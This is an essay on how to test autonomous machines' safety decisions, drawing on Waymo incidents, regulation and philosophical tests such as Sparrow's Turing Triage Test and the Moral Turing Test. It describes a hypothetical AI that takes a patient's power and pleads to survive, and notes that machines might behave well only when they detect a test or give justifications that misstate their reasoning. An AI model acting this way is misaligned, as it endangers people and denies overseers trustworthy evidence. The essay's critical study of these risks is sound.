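# Testing whether autonomous machines make safe decisions around people

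## What a safety test of an autonomous machine has to decide

An autonomous machine chooses and carries out actions in the physical world without a person commanding each one. Examples include driverless taxis, pavement delivery robots and parcel drones. Before a company deploys one near people, someone has to judge whether it will make safe decisions on its own. Philosophers have proposed tests for this, including Roman Krzanowski and Kamil Trombik's Machine Safety Test, and engineers and regulators already run others. All of these tests rely on a few ideas, most of which can be illustrated with a single street scene.

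### A pedestrian behind a van

A pedestrian steps out from behind a van at the kerb into the path of a driverless car, which has a second or two to respond. The car perceives her when its sensors pick up a shape at the van's edge and its software classes the shape as a person. It predicts whether she will keep walking, freeze or turn back. It chooses whether to brake, swerve, sound the horn or combine these, then acts by sending the command to the brakes or the steering. If it can no longer carry on safely, perhaps because a sensor has failed or because it has hit her, it falls back by stopping, staying put and calling for help.

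Suppose instead that she steps the other way, onto the pavement, in front of a delivery robot moving at walking pace. The robot can stop almost at once, but predicting her next move is harder than braking, because if the robot halts across a narrow pavement she may walk round it into the traffic. A drone flying low along the same street can climb, unlike the car and the robot. Switching off can be a safe fallback for another machine, but the drone would fall on her.

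*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's technical rules for approving driverless vehicles, splits driving in a similar way. It separates operational functions that take milliseconds, such as braking for a hazard as it emerges, from tactical functions that take seconds, such as picking a lane or judging a gap. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), extends the tactical functions to perceiving the surroundings and planning, deciding on and executing manoeuvres, and gives "choosing the proper speed" as one example.

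The speed a machine chooses before anyone appears often determines whether it can stop in time. For example, a car might need half a second to react and then brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. From a speed of *v* metres per second, it travels 0.5*v* + *v*²/16 metres before it stops. That is about 9.5 metres at 20 mph and about 18 metres at 30 mph. If a pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead, the car stops in time from 20 mph, but from 30 mph it hits her at about 22 mph.

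Something very similar happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A driverless taxi from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school when a nine-year-old hurried across the road between two queued cars. The taxi braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at impact as below 6 mph. It also gives an estimate from the company's own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, which means more than five times the energy.

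That comparison is for the "same situation", which apparently includes the approach at 17 mph. It leaves open whether a careful driver would have been going that fast there, which is the question that interests the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened an investigation five days later, describes the issue as whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children and double-parked vehicles nearby.

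### When nothing is broken

No one has suggested that a part of the car broke in Santa Monica. A burst brake line, for example, would have been a component failure. If the brakes work but the machine uses them too late or not at all, that is a decision failure. The term also covers earlier stages, such as software misreading the picture from a working camera.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, and then sometimes set off again before the bus had folded away its stop arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA, explains why. The software had a feature to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, a car waiting at a school bus sometimes calculated that it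 might be in the way, and moved off. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions. The sensors that detect pedestrians stayed "fully functional" throughout, so an inspection of brakes, cameras and steering would not have found the problem.

Traditional product-safety methods were developed for failures of physical parts, such as a burst brake line. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the usual steps: divide the product into components, assume that accidents come from components failing, estimate how likely each failure is, and combine the estimates. This works well for brakes because parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, and a second brake circuit gives real protection. If each circuit fails independently once in 10,000 trips, both fail together once in 100 million. Software, however, can make the same wrong choice every time the same situation occurs,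 and a second copy of the program will make it too.

Standards bodies have accepted the main point of Leveson and Thomas's criticism, which one might otherwise discount a little because they are promoting a rival method. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on safety terminology, explains that ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of a road vehicle's electronics, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers risk that arises "even without system failure". EU law makes the same distinction, using the terms functional safety and operational safety.

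The line is less clear than the brake example suggests. The European Commission allows that a fault can lie in software, and it defines malfunction by what the designers intended. Waymo's designers intended the cars to wait for school buses and also to keep out of their way, so it is unclear which intention the cars violated when they drove off. The problem may be worse for a machine that learned its behaviour from examples, since nobody wrote down an intention for each case. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes the long-standing functional-safety methods as problematic for functions of this kind. A tester can accept this ambiguity, provided the test involves more than looking for broken parts.

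### The parts of a test

Testers first need to know the machine's operational domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which its maker designed it and a regulator approved it. The domain might be daylight driving on dry streets with a 30 mph limit in one named district. A pass applies only to that domain. Even within it, safety can vary with the conditions, as it did in the intersection study's worked example.

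Within the domain, testers write scenarios with specific numbers, because a description like "a pedestrian steps out" is too vague to run the same way twice. A scenario might have a van at the kerb, a car approaching at 20 mph, and an adult walking at 1.4 metres per second who comes into view 12 metres ahead of the car.

The European Commission distinguishes nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Nominal scenarios are ordinary situations in the machine's operating domain, such as passing the van when nobody is behind it. Critical scenarios involve something rare or awkward that calls for emergency action, such as a child running out or low sun blinding the camera. Failure scenarios test what the machine decides to do when a part breaks, such as the front camera failing just before the machine reaches the van.

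To judge the result, testers need a specification, a written statement of which choices count as safe. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives an example of a safety goal for a case where a pedestrian is about to step out between parked vehicles: "Collisions with vulnerable road users must be prevented." This is a reasonable goal, but no moving car could meet it as a specification, because someone can always step out closer than the car can stop. A usable specification has to state how slowly the car must pass the parked vehicles, how much room it must leave and how soon it must brake.

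Some risk, called residual risk, remains even when the machine meets its specification and every safety measure works. Under EU rules, the manufacturer sets the criteria for judging this risk, taking into account accident data, the state of the art and the performance of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles.

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, divides a test case into four elements: the state beforehand, the input, the expected outcome and the state afterwards. Its running example is a restaurant robot that must stay below 0.8 metres per second and must not crash into people. The speed limit is easy to turn into a test case, but the rule about crashing is harder because it is unclear whether a robot that has already stopped fails when a diner shoves a chair back into it. Someone must decide the expected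 outcome before the test begins, and must do so for a finite set of cases chosen from endless possibilities.

A tester can run these cases as black-box tests, observing only the machine's inputs and outputs. In white-box testing, the tester also examines the code, the internal signals or the learned model. Black-box testers can use the same scenarios for machines of quite different design, but they can't always tell why a machine behaved as it did. A car may brake for a test dummy because the software recognised a person or because it brakes for anything upright, and the tester can't tell which from the outside.

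*SafePlanner* (2026) shows how access to a system's internal messages can help testers. It tested the planning stage of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 test cases. The tests were searching for hazards, so these figures don't give an accident rate. The researchers sorted the behaviours partly by reading the planner's internal messages, such as the reason for a stop.

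Engineers also separate verification, which checks whether the machine meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is right. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines on landing, which it detected through very sensitive sensors in the legs. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements left it out, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the ground. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the accident to the computer's false belief that the craft had landed, which led it to issue an unsafe command. The software could have passed verification perfectly, because the requirements themselves were incomplete. The school-bus problem also called for a change to the rule, and Waymo changed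 its software so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying still.

### Two ways to get the verdict wrong

A tester can pass an unsafe machine or fail a safe one. Passing an unsafe machine harms people near it, most of whom didn't buy it, ride in it or agree to the experiment. Failing a safe machine costs its maker money and harms the people it would have spared. Imagine human drivers who injure one person per million miles and a machine that injures half as many. Keeping the machine off the road for 50 million miles of driving means 25 extra injuries. None of those 25 people will know that a test result contributed to their injury, so a regulator can expect far more blame for passing an unsafe machine than for failing a safe one. The maker's incentives mostly favor passing the machine.

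The school-bus repair may be a case of the first error. Waymo's engineers validated the new software, and every affected car had it by 17 November 2025. The company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported, but the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that month. A year later the regulator opened a formal query into the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents came after the repair was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The repair may have fixed the cause the engineers had found, and the later incidents may have had a different one, but a child crossing in front of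 the bus would be in danger either way.

With a given amount of evidence, regulators who set a stricter pass mark will approve fewer unsafe machines but reject more safe ones. They can ease this trade-off by approving a machine for a narrower range of conditions or by monitoring it after release. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles were adopted in June 2026. Session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe these rules as relying less on strict pass/fail tests than on monitoring, the maker's safety management and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe.

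### What a test has to check

Whatever the machine, a test of its decisions has to cover five things.

1. Hazard recognition, including hazards that the machine can't yet see. A van that could hide a child is a reason to slow down before there is any child. EU rules demand "anticipatory behaviour" around pedestrians whom something hides from view, and the 2026 amendment has testers of automated parking send moving objects across the car's path, some of them from behind an obstruction.

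2. Harm by action and by omission. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe: the machine doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. The car behind the van might not brake, might brake hard for a shadow with a motorcycle close behind, might brake late, or might release the brakes before a second child follows the first. At the school buses the cars stopped correctly and then didn't stay stopped. Standing still can be the harmful choice as well, and *SafePlanner* counted immobility among its hazards alongside collisions.

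3. Conduct at the edge of the operational domain. The machine has to recognise that it is about to leave the conditions for which it has approval, and respond. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. So perception had worked and the choice was wrong. As an interim remedy, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records, the company narrowed the domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding.

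4. Fallback. For cars, EU rules ask for a stop in the safest possible place, with gentle braking where the vehicle's condition allows, and the car may move again only after a check that the cause has gone. Testers also need to look at what happens after an impact. In Santa Monica a Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, and NHTSA is investigating that response along with the approach speed.

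5. Response to people who behave unexpectedly. The European Commission includes "reasonably foreseeable" errors and misuse by passengers and other road users in its definition of operational safety, so a maker can't excuse a collision merely by pointing out that the pedestrian broke the rules. How much counts as foreseeable depends on the place: a child who runs into the road is far less of a surprise outside a school at half past eight than on a motorway at midnight. Testers need pedestrians who hesitate, turn back, wave the machine on or step in front of it to see what it will do.

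## How a test of safe conduct differs from a test of moral standing

Hazard recognition, fallback and the other items on that list concern what a machine does around people. Philosophers who propose tests for machines have often asked instead whether the machine deserves moral concern, can be blamed for its actions, or talks sensibly about right and wrong. A tester who confuses these qualities with safety could approve a dangerous machine because it gave a good account of its values.

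### Four properties that come apart

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. It is a moral agent if it can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Moral judgement here means the ability to say whether an act is right or wrong, and why. Safe conduct means choosing actions that keep the risk to people within the limits of the specification.

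A newborn baby has moral standing, but it has no moral opinions, nobody holds it responsible for anything, and it doesn't act safely, since it will roll off a table. A chatbot can write a decent paragraph on why robbery is wrong, but few people think that deleting it would wrong it or that it deserves blame, and it controls no machine that it could stop to avoid hurting someone. A robot vacuum cleaner that moves slowly and stops when it touches a foot acts safely, though it has no moral opinions.

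Moral agency without moral standing is harder to find. A drunk driver is a moral agent who behaves dangerously, but also has moral standing. The best candidate is probably a company. Courts hold a company responsible for knowingly selling bad brakes, yet hardly anyone thinks a company matters for its own sake, separately from the people who own it or work there. Philosophers dispute whether companies are really moral agents or the law just treats them that way for convenience.

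Robert Sparrow (2012), in *Can machines be people*, argues that a machine can't be a moral agent unless it has the moral standing of a person. If a machine is responsible for its actions, it must be possible to punish it. Punishment can be unjust, and the worst injustice would be to execute an innocent machine. But if destroying the machine wrongs nobody, neither that nor any lesser punishment is unjust. Companies are an awkward case for this argument, since fining an innocent company does seem unjust, although Sparrow could answer that the injustice falls on the shareholders. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* gives a more optimistic view of machine agency, and predicts that future robots will act on beliefs, desires and values that they can partly revise for themselves. A safety tester doesn't need to settle this dispute, because testing whether a car brakes doesn't require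 knowing whether it deserves punishment.

### The Turing Triage Test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people should accept a machine as intelligent if it could take a human's place in a typed conversation. Sparrow's *The Turing Triage Test* (2004) adapts this idea by putting the machine in the place of a hospital patient.

The reader plays the senior medical officer of a hospital that uses an AI to help diagnose patients. The AI reasons independently, and people who talk to it by telephone can't tell that it isn't human. A fire destroys the transformer that supplies the hospital while two patients are on life support. The damaged backup system is failing and will soon have enough power for only one of them. If the officer doesn't choose between them, both will die. The AI, which runs on its own battery, advises her on which patient is more likely to recover. She makes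 the decision, which may haunt her for years.

Then the AI's battery starts to fail, and the AI begins to draw on the hospital's remaining power, which endangers the surviving patient. The officer can switch the AI off, which will fuse its circuit boards and destroy it permanently, or she can cut off the patient's life support and keep the AI running. If she does neither, she will lose both the patient and the AI. The AI pleads with her for more power.

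Sparrow stipulates that no other life depends on the choice, and that the hospital can manage without the AI until it finds another source of advice. Otherwise the officer might save the AI for the sake of future patients, as she might save a generator, rather than because the AI itself has a moral claim on her.

On Sparrow's account, the machine has the moral standing of a person when the second choice, between saving the patient and saving the machine, is a dilemma about as difficult as the first. A dilemma needs good grounds on both sides, so it must sometimes be legitimate to let the patient die and save the machine. Neither hesitation nor regret at losing expensive equipment is nearly enough. The officer must be able to feel the same kind of remorse towards the machine itself as she could feel towards the patient she let die.

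The AI makes one recommendation in this story, about which patient is more likely to recover, and that recommendation doesn't affect the test's result. Sparrow is examining how people ought to respond to the machine, not how well it chooses. A driverless car that never hurt anyone could therefore fail a test that an AI passes despite having killed a dozen patients with bad advice.

Sparrow expects machines to fail the test because he thinks that our concept of a person depends on grief, sympathy and remorse, and that these make sense only towards creatures of flesh and blood with expressive faces and bodies. He rejects a popular view on which a person is anything with certain mental capacities, such as reasoning, self-awareness and long-term projects. One reason is that engineers who could build a machine with human levels of these capacities could presumably build one with more, so the view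 would eventually require the officer to save the machine every time.

To support this, Sparrow imagines a machine like a filing cabinet covered in flashing lights. Its engineer explains which light patterns mean pain and which mean happiness, and everyone adjusts their behaviour to spare it pain. Then she returns and says she was reading from the wrong manual. After that, he argues, no study of the machine's behaviour or structure could settle what it feels, or whether it feels anything. A lifelike android would raise the same doubt once people learned someone had built it.

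The filing cabinet example shows that people could be badly wrong about a machine's feelings, but not that the machine has none. Sparrow conceded part of this in 2012, when he wrote that moral standing doesn't depend on whether people recognise it. He also left open the possibility that some machines have a moral standing that humans could never recognise.

Sparrow also requires that the second choice be a dilemma for a *reasonable* person, because robot toys fool people easily and a sufficiently deranged officer might save a machine today. But as he admits, deciding whether a reasonable person would mourn a machine is more or less deciding whether it has moral standing. He therefore recommends the test as a thought experiment to show what a claim of machine personhood commits someone to. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* also relies on argument rather than on a machine's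 performance. Under its Difference Test, anyone who gives two kinds of being different moral status must name a relevant difference between them.

Moral standing would matter to safety engineers only because it could change which choices count as safe. A tester would still have to find out whether the machine makes those choices. At present a specification can require an empty car to crash into a wall to spare a pedestrian, since only the car is lost. Sparrow makes a similar point about war. He argues that sending robots in place of soldiers is progress only while robots matter less than soldiers, and that if robots became persons, commanders would have to take as much care of them as of soldiers.

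### Marking a machine's moral answers

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the Moral Turing Test in 2000. Allen, a philosopher of mind, recalled in an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that he had started by asking whether a computer could work through ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's. The test can be run without deciding which theory is right. A judge discusses morality with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

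A machine could pass this test just by talking well, so Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered giving the judge anonymous descriptions of the human's and the machine's actions. This version is much closer to a safety test, and it can cover failures to act. *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics* gives the example of the Uber car that failed to brake for a pedestrian in Arizona, and expresses doubt that any existing machine could meet the standard.

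The design has a flaw, though. Judges can identify a machine because it behaves better than people do, and it would then fail the test. In the comparative version, judges instead say which of the two parties acted less morally, and the machine passes if they don't pick it more often than the human.

Comparing a machine's morality with a human's is too lenient a test for a machine that can kill someone. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of car journeys, each with one human driver and one machine, and the machine passes if they call it less moral in fewer pairs than the human. The machine is the more considerate driver in 60 pairs, but in one of the other 40 it runs over a child. It still passes, because judges call the machine less moral 40 times and the human 60 times.

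James Moor, another philosopher of machine ethics, suggested a test of competence in which examiners ask the machine to justify its decisions as well as state them. This ought to catch a machine that reached the right answer by luck, or by reacting to a word in the question. For example, in Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Allen describes an experimental moral-advice system that users could set off with quite simple keywords. But a justification is good evidence only if it describes the reasoning that produced the decision, and a program, like a person, can give a justification that doesn't match how it decided.

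In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed was the first systematic version of the test. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, then a leading language model. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates to explain why each of ten briefly described acts was or wasn't wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Raters picked the best human answer for each act. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same task with a length limit and kept its first attempt.

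The researchers then analysed the responses of 286 American adults, who compared the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a machine had written any of them. The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4 had passed the comparative test, and the preference for its answers was consistent but modest. The median overall score was −1.4 on a scale from −10 (choosing GPT-4 every time) to +10 (choosing the human every time).

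Next the participants learned that a machine had written one answer in each pair, and tried to pick it out. On average they chose correctly about 71% of the time, though Aharoni and colleagues had predicted that they would do no better than chance, and 80% of them got more than half the pairs right. So GPT-4 failed the imitation test, possibly because its answers were noticeably better, or just because they were noticeably longer, at an average of 405 characters against the students' 324.

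A published response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes LLMs' higher moral ratings to style. A similar concern applies to *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), because good prose tends to increase perceived expertise.

The closest thing to a replication is *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which used different dilemmas and two models from the older GPT-3.5 family. One dilemma was whether to push a person off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The researchers paid participants for each correct guess about whether a person or a model had written an answer. Participants were right 64% of the time for the earlier model and 71% for the later one, so the more advanced model was, if anything, easier to spot. In the most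 personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, participants agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. But overall they agreed less with answers they *believed* a machine had written, regardless of who had actually written them.

Garcia and colleagues also had the earlier model's answers rewritten to be shorter and to contain typos. The detection rate fell below 60% but stayed above chance. These changes made the model better at passing for human without improving its moral judgement.

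In both experiments the judges read text about imagined situations, and the models never had to act. A model can explain very well why running people over is wrong even if it cannot recognise a person in a camera image.

### Imitation or accountable reasoning

Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argued in *Against the moral Turing test* that imitation is the wrong basis for judging an autonomous system, even if judges compare actions instead of conversation. A machine can deceive the judges, give acceptable answers from inadequate reasoning, or match a human while doing worse than it could.

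They want verification instead, by which they mean something more demanding than the engineer's usual check against a specification. They want designers to make the machine's reasoning transparent and explicitly represent the norms behind each decision, so that an inspector can hold the machine to account and predict its behaviour.

Their point about inferior performance is convincing for driving. If Waymo's estimate for the Santa Monica collision is right, a car that perfectly imitated an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at more than twice the speed that Waymo's car did.

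There is good evidence for the point about reasoning too. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) took 30 moral scenarios and changed a few words in each to change the meaning. In one, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. In the altered version, they pay off debts before buying food for their children. People's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while the rating from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rose from 3.7 to 3.81. A tester who used only the original sentence would have concluded that the model and the public broadly agreed. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when new, and a stronger one may well respond to the change, but a tester can't assume that it will.

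However, the researchers found this flaw by changing the question and seeing how the answer changed, without having to examine the model's internals. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports another finding made this way: language models favoured inaction over action, and "no" over "yes", even when two versions of a dilemma were logically identical. Bad reasoning often shows up in behaviour if the tester chooses the cases well. For example, someone who suspects that a car brakes only for upright shapes can test this by putting a dummy in a wheelchair in front of it.

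Some still defend imitation, including Einar Duenger Bohn, who did so in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further reply in 2025. But the best case for behavioural evidence doesn't rely on imitation. Turing used behaviour as a sign of thought, which is hidden, whereas a safety tester is interested in the behaviour itself. If a car gave every pedestrian enough room on every journey it ever made, no pedestrian would have grounds to complain about its reasoning. Deception also matters much less here, because a machine that acted safely on every occasion would be safe even if it were pretending.

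Testers observe a machine in only some situations and have to infer how it will behave in others. A car whose software recognised the test track could behave perfectly there and nowhere else. Arnold and Scheutz have a strong argument here, because knowing how a machine reaches its decisions can help a tester predict what it will do in untested situations.

Inspection can also miss dangers, though. An inspector of Waymo's software would presumably have found a norm requiring the cars to wait for school buses, but the cars drove off anyway because of a bad prediction. An explicit norm gives little protection if the machine misjudges what is happening on the street. A machine that learned its behaviour from examples may have no written norm to inspect. Accountable reasoning therefore seems valuable when added to behavioural testing, but it is unlikely to replace it well.

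### Whether a safe machine needs moral competence

In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) call autonomous software "ethically blind" because its decisions involve no explicit moral reasoning. They think a machine acting without supervision can't be safe unless it is sensitive to how its actions affect people. This sensitivity needn't amount to full moral agency. Sparrow describes their aim as machines that act more or less ethically by themselves. In Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach calls this a practical challenge that will become more pressing as robots begin to care for the elderly and housebound.

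Krzanowski and Trombik hold that machines only follow behavioural rules. If so, the people who chose the rules did the moral thinking, and a tester has to find out what the rules make the machine do. Their Machine Safety Test, a staged examination, is meant to show this.

Waymo's repair for the school buses seems to support Krzanowski and Trombik's position. Whether waiting for a bus matters more than keeping out of its way is a moral question, though an easy one. The engineers answered it, so the cars did not need a view about the value of children.

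But the engineers made that change only after the cars had been driving past stopped buses, and Wallach and Allen are worried about conflicts that nobody has foreseen. A car that weighed consequences might have stayed put from the start, if it gave enough weight to a child it couldn't yet detect. Or it might have relied on the same bad prediction and driven off.

Sparrow raises a related problem for the roboticist Ron Arkin's proposal to give military robots an "ethical governor", software that detects a serious risk of unethical behaviour and then either restrains the robot or alerts a human operator. Sparrow argues that a robot that doesn't already appreciate the ethical significance of its options will miss some of the cases in which it ought to stop. A delivery robot that should call for help when its rules don't fit the situation faces the same problem, because it first has to notice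 that they don't fit.

The designer of the delivery robot could respond with a cruder rule, such as having the robot slow down and call an operator whenever someone is within two metres and it can't predict her path. This requires no grasp of ethics, and a tester can count the hazards the rule misses and the false alarms it raises. There will be many false alarms, and some will be dangerous on a narrow pavement, where a halted robot may send a pedestrian into the road.

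A safe machine must at least detect morally relevant facts, such as that the shape by the van is a person, and probably a child. It also needs some ranking of harms, so that it will dent its bumper to avoid breaking someone's leg. In a narrow operational domain, people can work out most of that ranking beforehand and write it into the specification. Krzanowski and Trombik's description seems adequate in that case.

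It fits less well when the machine takes open-ended instructions. Suppose an elderly man asks his home robot for his sleeping tablets, and an hour later asks again. He has a right to run his own life, but he may have forgotten the first dose. A rule against bringing medicine twice would be wrong for someone whose doctor prescribed two doses. A robot that handled the full range of such household requests well would have something very like moral judgement. Krzanowski and Trombik could insist that it was still following rules, though more complicated ones, but that disagreement would be mostly about words. Either way, the tester would watch what the robot brought. Before the trial, though, someone has to write down what it *should* bring, and the man, his doctor and his daughter might each write something different.

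## A staged examination modelled on the licensing of pilots

Airline pilots study theory, practise in simulators, fly with an instructor and then spend many hours flying as junior pilots. In *Just Machine Test (JMT)*, Krzanowski and Trombik (2017) proposed examining autonomous machines in much the same order. They published a fuller version in 2021 and renamed it the Machine Safety Test.

### From a just machine to a safe machine

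The Machine Safety Test has two objectives. Examiners should verify that the machine is safe to be around people "in general circumstances", and that its propensity to do harm, by "intention", design or neglect, is as narrow as reasonably possible. Krzanowski and Trombik accept that some possibility of harm will remain. They use "safe" and "narrow" in their ordinary senses and admit that the terms may need further work.

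In 2017 they had the broader aim of verifying a machine's general moral aptitude. Passing an examination for nurses or housemaids would not count, just as winning at chess doesn't prove that a machine can think. By 2021 they said that the test did not measure moral aptitude at all. They argued that ethics in the full sense needs free will, consciousness and an understanding of responsibility, which no algorithm can supply. Krzanowski and Polak (2025) still argue in *Machines are not like us* that there is a fundamental gap between people and machines.

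The change helps, because examiners no longer have to detect a quality that nobody knows how to measure. But the stages hardly changed, and the 2021 version still describes the apprenticeship as a check on whether the machine can "think and act morally". The safety objective also became broader. In 2017 the machine only had to be safe for its "intended use", which is close to an operational domain. The 2021 version requires safety in "general circumstances", which has no obvious boundary, although a pavement robot, for example, doesn't need to be safe on a motorway. Krzanowski and Trombik wonder whether some machines should pass only the levels that suit their design, which would remove most of this difficulty.

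### The four stages

1. Interview. Examiners discuss imaginary cases with the machine to find out whether it understands its rules and can reason with them.
2. Staged situations. Examiners arrange a complicated situation and watch what the machine does.
3. Real situations. These begin under controlled conditions and become open-ended. Krzanowski and Trombik favour situations that involve conflicts and dilemmas.
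4. Apprenticeship. The machine does real work under close supervision.

The later stages carry more weight. At every stage the machine should be able to explain its decisions, which Krzanowski and Trombik call a white-box requirement. This is weaker than white-box testing in engineering, since a machine can explain its decisions even if no one can read its code.

This order allows a trainee skipper who doesn't know the right-of-way rules to fail in a classroom, without endangering anyone on the water. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) describes a similar system of approval "gates" for licensing drivers, pilots and maritime operators, and considers one for self-driving cars.

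Examinations for people can be short because examiners take many abilities for granted. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, point out that no US state tests whether a learner can recognise a fallen power line or a flooded road, presumably because everyone can. An examiner can't assume that a machine will recognise such hazards, or that it will respond sensibly when it does. One Waymo car detected flood water and carried on.

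Sivak and Schoettle also question the value of experience in easy conditions. Months of daylight driving help prepare a teenager to drive at night, but they won't help a car that lacks suitable sensors for the dark. They wrote this in 2015, and software that learns from driving data may carry over more from one condition to another than they allowed. Their objection mainly counts against using the stages as training. The stages can still filter out a bad machine early, and Sivak and Schoettle themselves support a restricted licence that excludes, say, snow and darkness until the car passes a harder test.

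A licence also identifies a person to hold responsible. According to *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a US Navy commanding officer who qualifies a pilot trusts that pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions, and the pilot is ultimately responsible for the aircraft. An autonomous aircraft has no such person aboard. California's traffic police had the same problem with driverless cars, because the law let them ticket only a licensed human. From the summer of 2026, the state can fine the manufacturer instead, as newmobility.news' *No driver, no excuse* (2026) reported.

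Despite these differences, some engineers and social scientists favour the comparison. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists do. That may well be true, but a weak examination could build trust too. For a 2025 motor show in Munich, the city's technical university (TUM, 2025) invited developers to apply for a "symbolic, PR-accompanied" driver's licence. The inspection company DEKRA was to test their systems beforehand, and the public would have needed to know what those tests involved to judge what the licence was worth.

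### What an interview can show

Turing (1950) compared his imitation game to a viva voce, the oral examination that teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". A good examiner follows up an answer with a question the student couldn't have prepared for. Krzanowski and Trombik prefer a free-ranging interview to a fixed list of questions because a programmer can easily supply the answers to a standard test.

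Even so, the interview has the same weakness as the Moral Turing Test, because a machine that talks well about a rule may not follow it. Krzanowski and Trombik themselves warn that there may be nothing behind a clever answer except software. They also dismiss the imaginary case in Sparrow's Turing Triage Test as a poor guide to practical decisions, so it is odd that their own interview relies on imaginary cases.

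Bad answers are probably more useful to the examiner than good ones. If a home robot says it would bring a second dose of sleeping tablets without checking the first, the examiner can identify the danger without a physical test. Many machines can't be interviewed, though. A drone's flight software can't answer questions, and if its maker adds a language model to answer them, the examiner may be interviewing a component that has no part in flying the drone.

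### Staging a situation

For the second stage, Krzanowski and Trombik suggest borrowing from well-known psychology experiments. In Stanley Milgram's studies at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a man in another room. The shocks were fake, but in the best-known version 26 of 40 volunteers went up to the maximum. In the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, students played guards and prisoners in a mock prison, and the researchers stopped the experiment after six days because the guards had become cruel.

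Later research has cast doubt on both experiments. Gina Perry and colleagues analysed Milgram's archived records and reported in 2020 that, in 18 of 23 variations, volunteers who fully believed they were hurting the man gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. Thibault Le Texier studied the Stanford archives and reported in 2019 that the researchers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners, and that the guards knew what results the researchers hoped for. A third model on the list, a 1972 study, has a similar problem. People who found a coin in a phone booth were far more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers, but the effect did not appear when the study was repeated two years later.

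Examiners of machines could make the same mistakes. A car's software may respond differently to a foam dummy on a test track than to a person, much as some of Milgram's participants behaved differently because they suspected a trick. The way an examiner arranges the scene can also determine the result, perhaps unintentionally. Experiments like Milgram's were also designed to show how a situation affects people in general, so they provide no standard for passing or failing an individual.

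Testing a machine under social pressure is still worthwhile. A stranger in a high-visibility jacket could wave a delivery robot into a busy road, or a confident visitor could tell a home robot to lock an old man in his bedroom. An examiner can stage either case safely with an actor.

### From the test track to the street

Krzanowski and Trombik consider self-driving cars a small preview of their test. They describe software development, driving in a controlled environment, driving with a supervisor and autonomous driving as essentially the test's four stages.

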